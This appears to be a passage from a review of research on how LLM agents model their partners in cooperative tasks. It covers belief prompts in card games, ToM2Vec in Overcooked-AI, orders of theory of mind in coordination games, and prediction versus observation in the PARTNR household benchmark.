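Even the smaller gain can't all be credited to modeling the partner, because the belief prompts also cover two opponents and make the model reason for longer. Yim and colleagues didn't test a prompt that covered only the teammate, or one that added reasoning about something else. They also report no error bars.

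Their sample output includes a good example of reasoning about a partner. The agent could have beaten its teammate's pair of nines with a pair of aces, but it passed, writing that playing the aces would take the lead away from its teammate, who had only eight cards left. But an agent that records other players' beliefs still needs to get the facts right. In its written beliefs for the same hand, this agent stated that it had no three of a kind, when it was holding three fours and three aces.

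*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of recorded beliefs, in which Hanabi prompts included a text graph of who knows what. In one position, a partner's hint points to a card that the agent must not play yet. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a weak model, correctly waited in 80% of trials with the correct graph, 10% with no graph, 12.5% with an outdated graph and 4.2% with a false one. The benefit therefore came from the graph's content rather than from the extra text.

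But the graph helped in only one position, because the other five were too easy for it to make a difference. Even there, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly only about 20% of the time, whatever graph it received. It reached 100% when a planner used the graph to cut its options to three. As in Guandan, narrowing down the moves helped more than describing what the players knew.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* offers a possible reason. In one five-player deal, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.5 when its prompt listed what every player could deduce about their own cards, and 15.4 when the researchers removed the list. It averaged 16.1 with a prompt that included the list, instructions to calculate probabilities from it, and strategy advice. A list of beliefs may be little use to a model without instructions for using it, though the differences are small and each score is an average of ten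 games. Across the 17 models, the fuller prompt helped most of the reasoning models and hurt nearly all the others.

### Vectors in place of words

A written guess such as "my partner is fetching a plate" commits the agent to one possibility, even if the partner is almost as likely to be fetching an onion. *ToM2Vec* replaces this guess with ten vectors, which are lists of numbers like those the model uses internally. In principle, the vectors can represent several possibilities at once.

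The training uses two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One copy plays the partner and writes out its reasoning before it acts. A program splits this reasoning into eight chunks and takes the model's internal state from the middle of each one, plus the states at the very start and end. That gives ten target vectors, $z_1$ to $z_{10}$. The other copy can't see the partner's reasoning and has to predict these vectors from its own view of the game. Training minimises

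$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k)$$

where $\hat z_k$ is the $k$th predicted vector. The loss is 0 when every predicted vector points in the same direction as its target. Game scores play no part in the training. During a game, the agent first predicts the ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them in its context.

The table shows average scores in three Overcooked-AI kitchens, with 30 games in each.

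| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 94.7 |
| Prompted to reason about the partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to write a summary of the partner's reasoning | 97.6 |
| Reasons three times and takes the majority choice | 98.7 |
| Adaptive ToM, which adjusts how deeply it reasons about the partner | 98.9 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Told the partner's actual intent and next action | 117.7 |

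Knowing the partner's actual plans raised the score by 23 points, slightly more than the value of one soup. ToM2Vec raised it by 12. At least for this small model, a prompt to think about the partner helped less than extra reasoning. The prompt added only 1.7 points, while reasoning three times and taking a vote added 4. ProAgent's ablation had no control like the vote.

ToM2Vec scored 9 points higher than the agent that learned to write summaries. Both had trained on the partner's reasoning, so that training alone can't explain the lead. Multiple-choice tests also gave direct evidence that the vectors carry information about the partner. On 300 questions of each type, ToM2Vec identified the partner's current subtask 62.3% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained model, and the partner's next action 64.0% of the time, compared with 55.3%.

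In another test, the researchers derived vectors from the wrong kitchen or from a partner intent on sabotage. In 98.6% of cases, the correct vectors made the partner's real reasoning easiest for the model to predict. But the researchers didn't have the agent play with the wrong vectors. A drop in its score back to about 95 would have tied the extra points directly to information about the partner.

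ToM2Vec also scored 17.3 points more than the untrained model when paired with GPT-5.4, an unfamiliar partner. Results outside Overcooked-AI are less convincing. In Hanabi, ToM2Vec scored 11.3, well above the untrained model's 8.9 but not significantly above the 10.6 of the agent trained to write summaries. In a negotiation game, the share of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%. The tests in the appendix of *ToM2Vec* show no significant difference from any baseline, although the main text reports a significant improvement over all of them. ToM2Vec and the untrained model with voting both scored 88% on a test of recognizing a cook's false belief about where an ingredient was.

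### Memory, reasoning or the partner model?

Better memory explains the shorter bomb games, and the shortlist of moves explains most of the improvement in Guandan. Longer reasoning could explain the small gains from prompts that only ask a model to consider its partner. The strongest evidence that a partner model helps comes from Hypothetical Minds with a skilled cook, the Hanabi position in which false beliefs removed the benefit, and ToM2Vec in Overcooked-AI. If extra reasoning alone would have earned 4 of ToM2Vec's 12 points, the partner model added about 8, which is less than half the value of one soup.

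How the agent uses a record also seems to matter more than the record's format. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) presents CoBel-World, a system for household tasks that keeps its beliefs in symbolic notation. With GPT-4o, the system needed 52 steps, compared with 55 when ordinary sentences replaced the notation and 68 without the component that updates the beliefs and makes predictions from them. Removing that component doesn't separate the effect of beliefs about the home from the effect of beliefs about the partner.

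A sensible prompt would therefore ask the agent to record the facts first, including what each partner has seen and heard. A one-line note such as "Charlie was told I'm in Room 8, but I'm still in Room 5" gives the agent what it needs to work out what Charlie might wrongly believe. Hypotheses about strategy are worth adding when the partner's habits affect what the agent should do and there will be enough chances to test them. Hypothetical Minds, for example, could never confirm a hypothesis in a game that lasts only three deliveries.

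## How many levels of reasoning about a partner are useful?

A prediction of a partner's next action can allow for the partner's own predictions about the agent. In Guandan, prompting for this second level helped some models but not others. Researchers call the levels orders of theory of mind:

- An agent of order 0 ignores its partner's reasoning and treats the partner as part of the environment, like a pot or a door.
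- An agent of order 1 assumes that its partner is of order 0, predicts what such a partner would do, and picks the action that goes best with it.
- An agent of order 2 assumes that its partner is of order 1. It therefore predicts the action of a partner who takes the agent to be of order 0.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, write the choice of an agent of order $k$, for $k$ of 1 or more, in essentially this form:

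$$\pi^{(k)}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \, Q(s, \hat a^{(k-1)}, a)$$

Here $\hat a^{(k-1)}$ is what a partner of order $k-1$ would do in situation $s$, and $Q$ is the future reward the pair can expect if the partner does that and the agent does $a$. The agent predicts the move of a partner one order below itself and then chooses the best response to it. An agent of order 0 skips the prediction and maximises $Q(s,a)$.

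These orders describe how an agent chooses its actions, whereas the second-order questions in the bomb-defusal game tested only whether an agent could report what a teammate realised.

### Two agents who must choose differently

In the simplest game that Mu and colleagues used, two agents choose A or B at the same time, without talking. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so the maximum over 15 rounds is 75 points each. Each agent knows what its partner chose in the previous round, and the game starts as if both had just made the same choice.

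Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An order-0 agent expects its partner to keep choosing A, so it switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

Two order-1 agents therefore each wait for the other to change, and both choose A for the whole game. Two order-0 agents both switch to B, clash again, and both switch back. An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent succeed immediately, because the order-0 agent switches to B while the order-1 agent stays with A. They keep succeeding because the order-0 agent has just seen its partner choose A, so it chooses B again, as the order-1 agent expects.

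An order-2 agent behaves like an order-0 agent here, so it clashes with an order-0 agent and succeeds with an order-1 agent. If the series continued, order 3 would stay and order 4 would switch. Mu and colleagues call two agents aligned when their orders are one apart, but in this game orders 0 and 3 would do just as well together, because the pair only needs one agent to switch and the other to stay.

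### What happened when Llama played

Mu and colleagues ran every pairing 30 times with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. Besides the choosing game, they used two grid games in which each agent must reach its own target within 30 steps, and the agents can't share a square or swap places. The second grid is so narrow that one agent must step away from its target to let the other through. In the last task, the agents had 100 steps to deliver onion soup in a version of Cramped Room rearranged to look the same from both sides. A failed run counts as the full 30 or 100 steps.

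| Orders of the two agents | Choosing game (points) | Grid 1 (steps) | Grid 2 (steps) | Kitchen (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

The last two pairs did far better than the rest in every task, and swapping the players' positions made little difference. More reasoning could greatly lower the score. An order-0 agent scored 75 with an order-1 partner, but an order-1 agent with the same partner scored 0. Pairing orders 1 and 2 had no real advantage over pairing orders 0 and 1, and was slightly slower in the kitchen.

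A score of 0 is much worse than chance. Two agents that flipped a coin every round would choose differently half the time and average 37.5 points. If they instead repeated a choice that worked and flipped a coin only after a clash, they would clash about once before their first success and average about 70 points. An agent following this rule would also average about 70 with a partner of order 0, 1 or 2, although it has no model of its partner. The choosing game is good evidence that a wrong assumption about a partner can trap a pair, but a high score does little to show that either agent understands the other.

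Randomness also seems to have raised some of Llama's scores. In another version, the agents saw running totals of their partner's choices instead of the last choice. Most mismatched pairs then averaged between 12 and 22 points. Mu and colleagues think the totals evened out as both agents switched back and forth, and a random difference in the model's choices then sometimes broke the tie. Two order-1 agents, which never switched, still scored 0.

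### Estimating the partner's order

To pick a compatible order, an agent has to know its partner's. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, had already argued that if people reason about each other only to a limited depth, a player has to estimate the other's depth to respond well. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent does this by repeating four steps:

1. It works out what a partner of order 0, 1 and 2 would each do next.
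2. It adopts one of these three predictions, based on how accurate each order has been so far.
3. It makes the best response to that prediction.
4. It sees what the partner actually did and updates the record of all three orders, including the two it didn't use.

They tried two rules for steps 2 and 4. Follow-the-Leader counts each order's wrong predictions and always uses the order with the fewest. Hedge gives each order a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, after every wrong prediction. It then picks each order with probability proportional to its weight. After one clash with an order-1 partner, for example, the weights for orders 0, 1 and 2 are 0.37, 1 and 0.37, so Hedge picks order 1 with probability 58%. After a second clash, the probability rises to 79%.

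The table shows average points in the choosing game.

| Partner | Follow-the-Leader | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 | 72.8 |
| Order 1 | 70 | 70.0 |
| Order 2 | 75 | 73.0 |
| A copy of itself | 0 | 68.2 |

Follow-the-Leader's scores match what one would expect if it breaks ties in favour of the lowest order. It would then start by treating its partner as order 0 and stay with its last choice, which works with partners of order 0 and order 2 because both switch. An order-1 partner also stays, so the pair loses one round before the agent corrects its estimate.

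When an agent is paired with a copy of itself, the correction never works. Both agents stay, so each infers that its partner is of order 1. Both then switch and clash again. Every order has now made one wrong prediction, so the tie sends both agents back to order 0, and the cycle repeats until the game ends. Hedge escapes this loop because two copies can draw different orders.

The same weakness appeared in the grid games, where two Follow-the-Leader agents took 20.9 and 27.2 steps on average, compared with 7.6 and 8.6 for two Hedge agents. In the kitchen, both pairs took about 51 steps, probably because a longer task with more possible actions gives two copies of the same agent more chances to fail to coordinate.

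One kitchen example shows how estimating a partner's order can help. The cooks' first four steps required no coordination, so the agent learned nothing about its partner's order. Then both headed for the pot. An order-0 partner tried to take the same square as the agent, while an order-1 partner waited. On the next step, the agent gave way to the order-0 partner, but with the order-1 partner it got ready to put its ingredient in the pot.

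Whether adapting beats simpler methods is less clear. In the choosing game, Hedge's scores are close to the 70 points the coin-flipping rule would earn. Mu and colleagues also had their agents play in the kitchen with a range of partners, including a planning program and an agent trained by population-based training. The adaptive agents averaged 48.1 steps with Follow-the-Leader and 49.2 with Hedge, while the agents with a fixed order took between 56.0 and 64.6. But the trained agent averaged 49.1 steps without estimating anyone's order. In the Overcooked-AI tests of ToM2Vec, an adaptive agent of this kind scored almost the same as one that reasoned three times and took a vote.

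### When the partner's order matters less

All the tasks in the main experiment are symmetrical, so two agents that reason alike get in each other's way until something makes them act differently. In a kitchen such as Asymmetric Advantages, the pair can use the layout to divide the work without considering levels of reasoning.

To test the limits of their result, Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choosing game, so that two responses to any choice would succeed, and raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.1 to 0.9. Two order-0 agents now averaged 40.5 points and two order-1 agents 54.3. An order-0 agent with an order-1 partner still scored about 74. But pairs of order-1 and order-2 agents, which should be compatible, averaged only 46.5 in one arrangement and 61.0 in the other. The lower figure is below the 50 points that random choices would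 earn. Pairs of order-0 and order-2 agents, which should clash, averaged 64.2 and 66.0. Because the researchers made both changes together, the experiment can't separate the effect of an extra option from that of noisier choices.

Using a single model probably made the clashes worse as well. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to name something, such as a city or a colour, that another player would not name. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time on average (32% for Llama-3.3), compared with 4% for pairs of people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing.

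Ballestero and colleagues also prove that two players running the same deterministic program on the same input will always fail at such a game. Follow-the-Leader nearly met these conditions when it played a copy of itself at a low temperature. In the naming experiment, pairing different models reduced the number of matching answers, and so did raising the temperature. A partner built on another model might therefore have broken some of Llama's ties by accident.

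Similarity helps when the players need to make the same choice. Copies of a model did so 72% of the time in the naming experiment, compared with 31% for people. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* reports a similar advantage in a simulated hunt, where two hunters do best by going after a stag together. Both hunters reasoned to the same depth, and they went after the stag more readily as that depth increased. Model capability also matters. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), which tests whether models can settle on the same answer, 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time. The other models succeeded around 20% to 30% of the time when the players had different information.

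### Does a second level ever pay?

A second level can be very useful when the partners have different roles. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a sender who knows where both players' tokens should end up on a 3-by-3 board, and a receiver who doesn't. The sender can communicate the receiver's target only through the route it moves its own token along.

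Two order-0 agents failed about 771 times on average before they could communicate every target. After a failure, the sender expected the same route to produce the same wrong response, but the receiver had already ruled that response out. An order-1 receiver can infer what the sender now expects and act accordingly. With an order-0 sender, this cut the failures to 49. When the sender was also order-1, failures rose to 139.

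The results changed when senders preferred short routes that passed through the receiver's target, as human senders tend to. An order-0 sender and an order-1 receiver then failed about 7 times, but an order-2 sender with the same receiver never failed. The order-2 sender could work out which routes the receiver might find ambiguous and avoid them. Two order-2 agents also never failed, although their orders were the same. Unlike the fixed agents that Mu and colleagues tested, they could use a lower order when it had predicted their partner better.

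*Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) found much the same in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Pairs of order-0 learners and pairs of order-1 learners failed to coordinate, while mixed pairs did well. Two order-2 learners succeeded because one came to treat its partner as order 0 and the other came to treat its partner as order 1. Going beyond order 2 brought no further benefit.

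For language models, the evidence for a second level is weaker. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Hanabi*, had 14 models play Hanabi and measured how well players understood each hint and how well the player giving it predicted that understanding. Every model was worse at the prediction. Understanding hints was also more closely correlated with game scores (0.76 versus 0.58), but with only 14 models that difference could be chance. In a small exploratory test by Sun and colleagues, adding deeper beliefs to the prompt lowered scores by 1.5 points in five-player Hanabi.

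In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared order-1 and order-2 managers, each leading four programming agents. After five rounds on one set of problems, the order-2 manager predicted its team less accurately than the order-1 manager with all five language models. On another set, it did better with two models, worse with one and the same with two. Shao and colleagues suggest that the order-2 manager was overthinking. Mu and colleagues' explanation also fits, because only the manager was given theory of mind, which made order 1 the natural choice. The comparison measured only the manager's predictions, so it doesn't show whether the team wrote better code.

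People don't usually reason very deeply either. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, cites an analysis of human play in which the average depth was 1.5. But an agent can't assume a fixed depth, because Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge found that people playing a competitive game adjusted their depth to that of their computer opponent. If people do the same when cooperating, an adaptive agent and its partner will each be estimating the other's depth, and a rule as rigid as Follow-the-Leader could have trouble again.

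## Does predicting a partner's next action beat watching the partner?

Every agent above order 0 starts by predicting what its partner will do next, but it could instead watch what the partner is doing now and respond to that. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches in simulated homes where a robot and a simulated human share the chores. Watching worked better, mostly because the agents did worse when they had to predict.

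### PARTNR

The homes and chores come from *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Meta with 100,000 tasks in 60 houses. Both agents receive the same instruction. Some tasks can be done in any order, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink. Others set an order, such as clearing the candles off the table before bringing the plates, or require certain objects to end up side by side. Some tasks need the human, because only the human can clean, fill or pour things and switch them on or off.

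Language models play both the robot and the human, choosing actions such as exploring a room or picking up a cup. The agents know the rooms and furniture from the start but usually have to search for the objects. They can't send each other messages, so bad messages can't affect these results.

Chang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 tasks in three arrangements. In the table, wasted effort is the share of successful actions that did not advance the task, counting only completed tasks.

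| Arrangement | Steps | Success | Wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 2,519 | 73% | 5% |
| Two agents, one model deciding for both | 2,298 | 74% | 4% |
| Two agents, each with its own model | 3,295 | 73% | 21% |

When each agent had its own model, adding a second agent made the job slower. The agents repeated work their partner had already done, and sometimes undid it. Searching separately didn't fully explain the slowdown. When both agents knew where every object was, separate models still took 42% more steps than a single model (1,916 versus 1,347), about the same proportion as before.

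Chang and colleagues conclude that knowing or inferring a partner's intent can make the work more efficient. Their comparison is weaker evidence for inference than this conclusion suggests, because a model that controls both agents decides what both will do and doesn't have to infer anyone's intent. The gap of about 1,000 steps measures how much poor coordination slows the work, but not how many of those steps an agent could save by reading its partner better. Central control also didn't always improve the success rate. On a separate set of test tasks, the single model was again faster but succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 63% for separate models.

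OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, had similar trouble. In *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025), it averaged 2,815 steps when it controlled both agents and 4,977 when each agent had its own copy. With every object in view, the separate copies were slightly faster, but step counts varied so much between tasks that the difference may be due to chance.

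### Watching, sharing and predicting

In the original PARTNR, the robot also sees whatever the human sees. Szlatincsán and colleagues removed this advantage, so that each agent had only its own view, and then added three features in every possible combination:

- Partner's state: while the agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0". It also sees the objects currently in its partner's view.
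- Object knowledge: when the agents are in the same room, their records of where things are update to match. This includes things that either agent saw earlier in another room, but nothing marks which agent the information came from.
- Prediction: whenever an agent plans, it has to name its partner's next action before choosing its own. Its prompt also lists the actions available to the partner.

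Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each of the eight combinations on the same 1,000 tasks with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. The same model always played both agents. The table shows the success rate in percent, first without prediction and then with it.

| Model | No shared information | Object knowledge | Partner's state | Both |
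|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 60.9 → 55.0 | 54.3 → 56.2 | 58.8 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 76.0 → 72.9 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 77.5 → 72.8 |
| Gemini | 80.4 → 76.0 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 81.1 → 78.6 |
| DeepSeek | 82.3 → 75.2 | 82.2 → 75.6 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Requiring a prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. The exception was Llama 8B with object knowledge alone, where success rose by 1.9 points, a difference small enough to be chance. On average, success fell by 3.9 points across all 16 comparisons.

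Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the smaller drops are individually uncertain. They calculate that 15 drops out of 16 would be very unlikely by chance ($p = 0.0005$) if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't quite, because they share tasks and models. Still, DeepSeek's largest drop is about four standard errors on its own, and the average fell for every model, so the harm is probably real, at least for these models.

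With all four models, agents that only watched succeeded more often than agents that only predicted, by 3.3 to 8.4 points. But watching didn't clearly raise success compared with having no shared information. It changed the rate by between −2.1 and +1.3 points, which could easily be noise. Watching did reduce wasted effort. The next table gives the average number of steps, followed by the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily, for runs without prediction.

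| Model | No shared information | Object knowledge | Partner's state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4,214; 62.3% | 4,914; 69.6% | 4,022; 58.5% | 3,781; 58.5% |
| Llama 70B | 3,056; 39.4% | 3,041; 43.0% | 3,425; 36.5% | 3,095; 36.5% |
| Gemini | 4,118; 44.3% | 3,081; 38.2% | 3,193; 33.0% | 2,911; 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3,857; 38.2% | 2,951; 34.8% | 3,112; 28.1% | 2,794; 27.5% |

Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for every model, including a drop from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek. Sharing object knowledge shortened episodes by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek but barely changed their success rates.

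When Llama 8B received object knowledge alone, its success rate fell by 6.6 points and its episodes became 17% longer. The harm disappeared when the model could also see what its partner was doing. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't connect the new information to its partner. If a cup appears on the kitchen counter in an agent's records, the partner may have just put it there, but a weak model may treat it as just another cup to move. This explanation is plausible, and marking each piece of information with its source would be an easy way to test it.

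Part of the benefit of watching could come from seeing the objects in the partner's view rather than knowing what the partner is doing. Szlatincsán and colleagues checked this indirectly by running the two Llama models with both agents always knowing every object's location. The partner's view then added nothing, but knowing the partner's state still reduced wasted effort, from 60.0% to 54.8% for Llama 8B and from 35.6% to 31.5% for Llama 70B.

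Neither kind of shared information greatly changed who did what. The robot completed between 52% and 61% of the subtasks in all 32 runs. It tended to finish first, probably because jobs that only the human can do often come last. For example, someone has to carry a cup to the sink before the human can wash it. Sharing information mostly shortened the time at the end when only the human was still working.

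### Recognising an action or anticipating the next one

The agents rarely start and finish their actions at the same time, so when one makes a prediction, the other is usually partway through an action. It isn't obvious whether the "next action" should be that one or the one after it, so Szlatincsán and colleagues scored every prediction in two ways. Either action counts as correct under the lenient score, but only the later one does under the strict score.

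Suppose the human is carrying a cup to a table and will then put it down. The robot sees "Walking in living_room_1" and predicts that the human will go to the table. The lenient score counts this as correct, although the robot has only named what it can already see. The strict score requires the robot to predict that the human will put the cup on the table.

A prediction can also be partly right. If the robot expects the human to pick up a cup and the human picks up a plate, the type of action is right but the object is wrong. The scores don't distinguish between objects of the same kind, so a prediction still counts as correct if the human picks up a different cup. The table shows the percentage of the robot's predictions about the human that were right when the robot had both the partner's state and object knowledge. The human's predictions about the robot were about as accurate.

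| Model | Type of action, lenient | Type of action, strict | Whole action, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 37.9 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama 70B | 55.5 | 35.4 | 23.2 |
| Gemini | 52.4 | 30.3 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek | 49.0 | 31.5 | 19.8 |

Even with the most shared information, the best model predicted the type of its partner's next action only about a third of the time, and the whole action less than a quarter of the time.

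Shared information helped the agents predict the type of action their partner would take much more than the main object or place involved. Compared with no shared information, it raised lenient accuracy on the type of action by about 15 points on average, for both the robot and the human. Among predictions with the right type, accuracy on the main object or place rose by only 4 points for the robot and 1 for the human.

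The runs in which both agents knew every object's location are the clearest test of what watching adds to prediction. For Llama 70B, seeing the partner's state raised the lenient score for the type of action by 8.6 points for the robot and 6.6 for the human, but the strict score didn't improve (−0.3 and −2.8). Watching made the agents better at naming their partner's current action but not at predicting its next one.

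The low accuracy is partly due to predictions made late in the task. Once the partner has finished for good, the only correct prediction is that it is done, and an agent in another room can't see that. In runs with no shared information, DeepSeek's robot made about 39% of its predictions after the human had finished. Under lenient scoring, it predicted the type of action correctly only 27.9% of the time in those runs, so it must have missed many of these cases. If it missed all of them, its accuracy while the human was still working would have been about 46%.

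The models that mentioned their partner most weren't the best at predicting its actions. With prediction on, DeepSeek mentioned the other agent in nearly all of its reasoning, but its robot was the least accurate of the four in the runs without shared information. With prediction off, the four models ranked in the same order for mentions as for success. The robot mentioned its partner in 10% of its planning steps with Llama 8B and 39% with DeepSeek.

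### Predicting a partner by asking what you would do

Knowing where objects were improved Gemini's predictions about as much as seeing the partner's state did, and improved them more by the strict score. Object locations don't describe the partner directly, but Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that they help because the agents project their own plans onto each other. An agent that knows its partner has the same information can work out what it would do in the partner's place and predict that.

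Self-projection would work unusually well in the experiment because the partner was a copy of the same model. A person, or a robot running another model, might clear the table in a different order. The experiment didn't test self-projection directly, and no run paired two different models.

*Mind or Message?* (2026) reports more direct evidence that models project, though it concerns preferences rather than plans. Models read a transcript and judged what another participant cared about most. The researchers kept the transcript the same and changed only the points the model itself would receive for different outcomes. The models were right 66.6% of the time when their own priorities matched the other participant's, but only 51.6% when their priorities were the reverse. Their own points would have made no difference if they had relied on the transcript alone.

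### Why did prediction lower success?

Szlatincsán and colleagues' main suggestion is that the agents committed too early. Suppose the robot predicts that the human will move a candle holder and goes to deal with a plant instead. If the human then explores another room, nobody moves the candle holder. Prediction reduced wasted effort in 11 of the 16 comparisons even as success fell, as one would expect if the agents kept out of each other's way but left more of the work undone.

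DeepSeek's results also fit this pattern. As the model received more information, its robot's lenient accuracy on the type of action rose from 27.9% to 37.1%, 43.8% and 49.0%, and the loss from predicting shrank from 7.1 points to 6.6, 5.2 and 2.4. But these are only four data points, and the extra information could have reduced the loss in ways other than improving accuracy. Gemini's results fit the pattern loosely, and the Llama models' results didn't fit it at all.

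Early commitment would be especially harmful when both agents do it. If each expects the other to fetch the candle holder, neither will, just as two order-1 agents in the choosing game each waited for the other to switch. In every run, either both agents had to predict or neither did. Mu and colleagues' results suggest that a predicting agent might do better with a partner that does the task without predicting.

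The longer prompt may also have hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that five models got worse at mathematics, question answering and coding as their input grew, even when the added material was mostly blank space. Every prediction also stays in the agent's history, so wrong ones accumulate. However, the descriptions of the partner's state lengthen the prompt too, and they didn't lower the success rates of the three stronger models. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain drops as large as DeepSeek's, although the benefit of knowing the partner's state could have offset some of the harm from a longer prompt.

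The list of the partner's actions may also have confused the models. In PARTNR, the robot's prompt now described five actions that only the human could perform. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two studies in which models became less accurate at calling functions when the list grew or included similar functions. But the software prevented the Llama models from choosing actions unavailable to their own agent, and they still did worse. DeepSeek's robot carried out a larger share of its chosen actions successfully with prediction than without it in all four settings, so it doesn't seem to have been choosing the wrong tools.

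The limit on reply length may matter more. Each reply could contain at most 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). With prediction on, the model had to fit its reasoning about two agents and the names of two actions into the space it had previously used for one of each. With a higher limit, prediction might hurt performance less, or not at all, but Szlatincsán and colleagues didn't vary the limit.

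A useful control would have been to ask for the prediction after the agent had chosen its action, then delete the prediction from the history. The prompt would still have listed the partner's actions, and the reply would have been about as long, but the prediction couldn't have affected what the agent did. If success had recovered, early commitment would have been the likely cause.

Accurate predictions can help, as they did when the ToM2Vec researchers told a small model its partner's actual plans. In *Moving Out*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a non-language-model agent to carry bulky objects with a partner, and it did worse when its predictions of the partner were replaced with random ones. The agents in PARTNR, by contrast, acted on predictions that were usually wrong.

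Prediction may also hurt stronger models less. When both agents knew every object's location, prediction lowered success in all four comparisons, bringing the total to 19 of 20 comparisons. Llama 8B's success fell by 6.2 and 2.3 points, while Llama 70B's fell by only 1.6 and 0.6 points, which could be chance. None of the four models in the main experiment was close to the best available in October 2026, so it is unclear whether prediction would still hurt a leading model.

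Watching also had an advantage that it wouldn't have in a real home, because the simulator gave each agent an exact report of what its partner was doing. A real robot would have to work this out from camera images and would sometimes get it wrong. Another language model played the human in these tests, and it may not have adapted when the robot left something undone. When Chang and colleagues paired language-model robots with real people, the people compensated for many of the robots' mistakes.

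### Next actions and overall goals

Predicting the teammate's next skill seemed to help ProAgent, but prediction did harm in PARTNR. The two tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In ProAgent's small kitchen, the teammate had only a few sensible things to do. A typical PARTNR episode has about 12 rooms, 56 pieces of furniture and 5 movable objects, and the agents often can't see each other.

In a task like that, an agent can know exactly what its partner wants and still have little idea what the partner will do next. If five books have to go into a box, the partner can start with any of them. Even when Llama 70B knew where everything was, it named the wrong type of action more than half the time by the strict score, perhaps because several next steps were equally reasonable.

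The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether agents should infer their partner's overall goal, because both agents had already read the instruction and had no goal to infer. By contrast, once the robot in the sofa example has inferred the woman's goal, it can hand her the right book without predicting which one she will pick up next. To test that kind of inference in PARTNR, researchers would have to give the instruction only to the human and let the robot work out the goal from the human's actions.

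## How do models misread a partner's goal?

A model can project its own priorities onto a partner, assume a sensible purpose that the partner doesn't have, lose track of what the partner has already done, be misled by irrelevant objects, or confuse help with hindrance. Some studies find these errors by having an agent act, while others show a model a scene and ask what the person in it wants.

### Plausible but wrong purposes

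Wan and colleagues examined failures on 100 Level 2 requests from HandMeThat, where the woman's words leave the object open but her earlier actions should settle it. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to infer her intention first, with their small trained model, and sorted the failures into three types:

- Planning failures: the agent looks for the object in the wrong place, skips a step or tries something impossible.
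- Redundant help: the agent gives her something that is already where she wants it, or that she has just handled.
- Wrong intentions: the agent brings an object that she doesn't want.

A single failure can involve a planning mistake, redundant help, a wrong intention, or more than one of these. GPT-4 Turbo failed about 64% of requests at this level but made planning mistakes in only about 20 of the 100 episodes, so at least about 44 failures involved redundant help or a wrong intention but no planning mistake. The small model failed about 26% of these requests, mostly because it picked the wrong object, and it largely avoided planning mistakes and redundant help.

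Some of GPT-4 Turbo's wrong guesses were sensible. When the woman was preparing soup, for example, it fetched a radish because some soups contain radish, which might have been helpful in a real kitchen. But every goal listed in the prompt was to put certain kinds of things in certain places, such as leftovers in the refrigerator, and none was to cook. The model relied on general knowledge about soup when the prompt gave it more specific information.

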